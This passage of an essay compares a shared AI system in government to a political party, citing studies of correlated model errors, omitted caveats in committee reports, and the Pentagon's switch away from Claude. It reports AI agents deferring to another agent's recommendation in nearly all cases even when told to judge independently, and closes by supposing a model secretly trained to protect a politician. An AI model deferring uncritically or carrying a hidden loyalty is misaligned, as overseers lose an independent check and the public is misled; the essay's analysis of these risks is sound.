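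People can give orders about using an AI's advice, though. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who refuses to see team members unless their work has been through AI at least once. This rule requires staff to use AI, not to agree with it. But where managers expect to see the AI's answer, employees will probably have to explain their decision only if they depart from that answer.

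### Mistakes that nobody campaigns on

Party unity matters most on questions that people already fight about. When Republicans in Congress declined to challenge Trump's tariffs, importers, reporters and Democrats were watching, and some importers sued. But branches that share an AI system can also share its errors on routine matters, such as how a ministry classifies a repair, and then even officials willing to object have no reason to look.

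*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this dull kind when eight models wrote reports for British parliamentary committees, using evidence from 120 real inquiries. In each inquiry, the researchers took a key claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrote it to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. When a report cited one of these claims, it left out both limitations 47% of the time. Reminding the models of a chair's duties reduced this to 33%.

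The exact rate is uncertain, because three people who checked a sample of the reports disagreed widely about what counted as leaving out a limitation. But the models left out limitations about equally often for witnesses on either side, so neither side would have had a special grievance. In this respect, shared errors are more dangerous than party discipline, because conflict between parties is unlikely to expose them.

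Voters can remove a party, and its rivals gain by exposing it. These checks are weaker for a shared AI system, which also makes it more dangerous than a party. In January 2027 Democrats will take over the House committees, and they will use the same AI tools as the Republicans did unless the House changes its list of approved tools. An election can therefore replace the people who read the summaries without replacing the system that writes them. Responsible party government works only if voters know whom to blame, and they cannot vote against a model. If every party relies on similar systems, none gains much by attacking them.

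Competing suppliers provide some of the missing rivalry. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending a decision to drop Claude, so he had a reason to favor its competitors. Speed is also easy for users to notice, whereas a supplier can point out a competitor's blind spot only if its own model doesn't share it.

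### Copies do not quarrel

Every party contains people who disobey. At least 26 ANC members voted against Zuma in a secret ballot, and officials in Liaoning invented figures for years even though the party was supposed to control them. Copies of one model have no careers or grudges of their own, so they won't hide bad news to keep a job, as officials in Wuhan may have done. But they also won't call a journalist after being passed over for a job.

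Xie and colleagues also tested whether one AI agent would overrule another. They simulated a scientific conference in which an area chair recommends whether to accept a paper and a program chair makes the decision. Each paper had three vague reviews opposing the real conference's decision and one detailed review supporting it. The agent playing the program chair, apparently the same model as the area chair, followed the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When the researchers told it to decide independently and to override any recommendation based only on a count of votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939 cases.

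Without the reminder, the final decision followed the three vague reviews 48% of the time, and the second chair hardly ever changed the outcome. Agreement isn't always a mistake, though, and the real conference may have been wrong about some papers.

Identical copies of an AI system are more dangerous than party members while a fault is hidden, but easier to correct once someone finds it. Caputo points out that when one of thousands of human officials is biased, a successful appeal corrects a single decision and may not change how that official decides the next case. If a court orders a correction to an AI system that handles every case, the correction reaches all of them. South Africa, by contrast, is still dealing with officials whom the ANC placed one at a time over 30 years.

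### Can one model argue both sides?

A shared model may be no more like a party than a shared law library is. Schneier and Sanders describe AI as a technology that increases the power of whoever uses it. A ministry can tell a model to defend a contract, an auditor can tell the same model to attack it, and the model will follow both instructions. No party would let its members argue so freely against one another. If opposed instructions are enough to produce independent criticism, most of the worry about sharing a model is unfounded.

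Some experiments support this objection. Models often fail to correct a mistake in their own output, yet correct the same mistake when it appears to come from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and reports it in most of the models tested. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across 14 open models. An auditor's copy of a model would read the ministry's text as someone else's work, so it might catch mistakes that the ministry's copy left in. However, these are mistakes that the model can already recognise.

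Instructions about a role can help too. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, models played a judge in real Supreme Court cases. The researchers inserted a false statement into one side's argument, usually about what a lower court had decided, and left the correct facts in the record. The models repeated the falsehood as fact in only 2.9% of rulings. They openly corrected it in 9% of rulings without a reminder of a judge's duties and in 25% with one. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84%, while two of the eight models hardly changed. Supreme Court cases are public, so the models may have remembered the true facts without checking the record.

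Other experiments show that giving a model a new role can do little to change its errors. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave one model three roles, a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and asked each whether a set of evidence supported a claim. Ji then measured how far their errors coincided, on a scale from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (errors on exactly the same cases). Across six datasets, pairs of roles scored between 0.29 and 0.98. The sceptic was fairly independent on two of the datasets, but the advocate and the expert made much the same errors on all six. Ji also tested seven rewrites of the instructions on 120 items. The panel got 49 of them wrong with the original instructions and with every rewrite.

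Opposed roles may also be no better than asking again. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave small open models the evidence on 300 factual claims. A single model judged 186 claims correctly. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority answer raised this to 196. The researchers also tested a panel in which two roles looked for evidence on opposite sides and an auditor checked what they found. Using the panel's verdict when it reached one, and the single model's otherwise, gave 195. Using an auditor from a different family of models didn't make the panel's verdicts more independent of the single model's.

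A simple formula shows how much information is lost when reviewers share errors. If *n* reviewers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much independent evidence as this many unrelated reviewers:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the formula to ten AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The judges were five open models, each asked in two different ways. Their average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. On the main dataset, judges asked in different ways shared as many errors as judges asked in the same way.

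The objection is partly right. Opposed instructions change what a model looks for and which argument it makes. An auditor who asks for the case against a contract will probably learn something from the answer. In this respect, a shared model is less dangerous than a party. But instructions can't supply facts that are missing from the model or the file.

### How hard is it to change suppliers?

A government can drop an AI model without waiting for an election, but how quickly it can do so depends on how many other systems the model is built into. The best test so far came when the Pentagon had to remove Claude from military systems that already relied on it.

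Before the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a senior official said the Pentagon would need an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Trump gave the military six months to replace Claude. By 10 September, about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, according to Michael, who said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. The South Korean news site iNews24, relaying a BBC report, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October. It had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained the model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company lost a court challenge in September.

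Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir runs Maven, a military data platform that had used Claude, so Sankar had an interest in saying this. Michael also had reason to make the change look easy. Even if the change was harder than they admit, it took the Pentagon a little over seven months. Hungarians needed 16 years to vote out Fidesz, and many of its appointees were still in office afterwards. On this point, a shared AI system is clearly less dangerous than a party.

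The Pentagon has an enormous budget, and several large companies were competing to replace Anthropic. Many public bodies lack these advantages. A small audit office might have only one supplier it can afford and nobody who knows how to move its files to another. Caputo warns that vendors could gain leverage over agencies that depend on them. He suggests that the government sign contracts that let it inspect the system and take its data elsewhere, and employ staff who can evaluate AI themselves. For the most important functions, he thinks the government should consider building its own systems.

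An office that replaces one company's AI model with another's escapes the first company's control, but the new model may make many of the same errors. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the same questions. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the formula the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

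Weaker open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. An auditor who wants a different opinion might therefore learn more from a cheaper, less accurate model than from a second leading one, although someone would have to sort through its extra mistakes.

### Could AI make oversight stronger?

The comparison with a party can also make the present look better than it is, because it suggests that a shared system would take away well-informed judgments that legislators and judges now reach on their own. Caputo writes that members of Congress divide their time among hundreds of subjects, that their staffs are small, and that agencies largely control the records their overseers use. A committee that can't understand an agency's file has no independent judgment about it for a shared system to take away.

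Caputo proposes a system that would let congressional staff question the full record behind a new regulation. They could ask which assumptions produced a cost estimate, or whether the agency had stretched the meaning of a word in the law. Suppose a rule would cost $900 million and save 100 lives. Its benefits exceed its costs if the agency values each life at $10 million, but not at $8 million. A legislator who learns this can challenge the figure in public. AI can therefore also lead rivals to argue about a dull technical choice, which is the opposite of the danger from shared errors.

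Courts could benefit in the same way if AI helped judges test an agency's science as well as its procedure. Party loyalty also helps officials work together, but it doesn't help judges understand technical evidence such as an emissions model. Better-informed oversight is the best reason to think that a shared AI system could be less dangerous than a shared party, and perhaps better than no sharing at all.

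Caputo accepts that AI can't make legislators want to oversee an agency. Legislators often lack that willingness under a cohesive unified government. The same tool might therefore help a committee run by the president's opponents a lot but do very little for one run by the president's allies. Caputo also worries that agencies will use AI explanations to promote their own proposals, by emphasising benefits or describing the alternatives unfairly. A committee that relied on such an explanation would get a one-sided account, even if it was clear.

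Party leaders can also use AI systems to gain more influence over their members. Schneier and Sanders warn that if legislative offices use AI mainly to write their party leaders' positions into bills, they hand their power to those leaders. A leader who gave every party member the same drafting tool could influence many small choices that a party whip has no time to supervise.

### Lawyers and statisticians

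A party is a poor match in so many ways that the legal profession might be a better comparison. Its members worked in every branch long before AI. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and many legislators attended the same kinds of law school and learned the same ways of reading a statute. Nobody orders them all to reach the same conclusion, and lawyers will argue for whichever side hires them.

People with opposing interests can still miss the same errors. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had given flawed testimony about hair evidence in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. The examiners had overstated how well they could match a hair to a particular person under a microscope. Defence lawyers had a strong motive to object, but few knew enough about the science to do so. Their failure to spot the error is much closer to the danger of a shared AI system than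 a senator's choice to stay quiet to protect a president.

A profession changes slowly, however, and its members learn different things from their cases. No company can retrain every lawyer overnight. A national statistics office is a better match, because many public bodies use its figures and a single change of method affects them all. The parliament, the central bank and the finance ministry may want different policies and still start from the same inflation rate.

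Argentina's government interfered with such a source. From 2007, the official inflation rate was far below what private economists measured. In 2011, after the government began fining economists who published their own estimates, opposition members of Congress started publishing an average of those estimates. The opposition had a motive, legal protection and another source of figures. People could also see that prices were rising faster than the government admitted, whereas hardly anyone outside a ministry would notice a misleading AI summary of a contract.

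| Feature of a shared AI system | Party | Legal profession | Statistics office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who rely on it can still want to object | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Rival parties can all depend on it | No | Yes | Yes |
| It can help opposite sides of one dispute | Seldom | Yes | Only with the same figures |
| One decision can change it everywhere | Partly, through its leaders | No | Yes |
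| It can affect almost any subject | Yes | Mainly legal questions | Only what it measures |
| Outsiders can inspect how it reaches its answers | Seldom | Partly, in published arguments | Usually, in published methods |

The legal profession is the better comparison for errors that come from similar training, particularly when people with opposed interests make the same errors. The statistics office is better for dependence on one supplier and for what happens when somebody interferes with the source. But the office publishes one price figure for everyone, so critics can all examine the same number. An AI system answers each official privately, and two officials who ask about the same contract may never compare answers.

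A shared model that somebody has secretly trained to protect a politician is more like a party than like a lawyer or a statistics office. It could protect that politician in a ministry, a committee and a court at once, as a party can. A lawyer with a hidden loyalty can spoil only a few cases, and a statistics office can falsify only what it measures.
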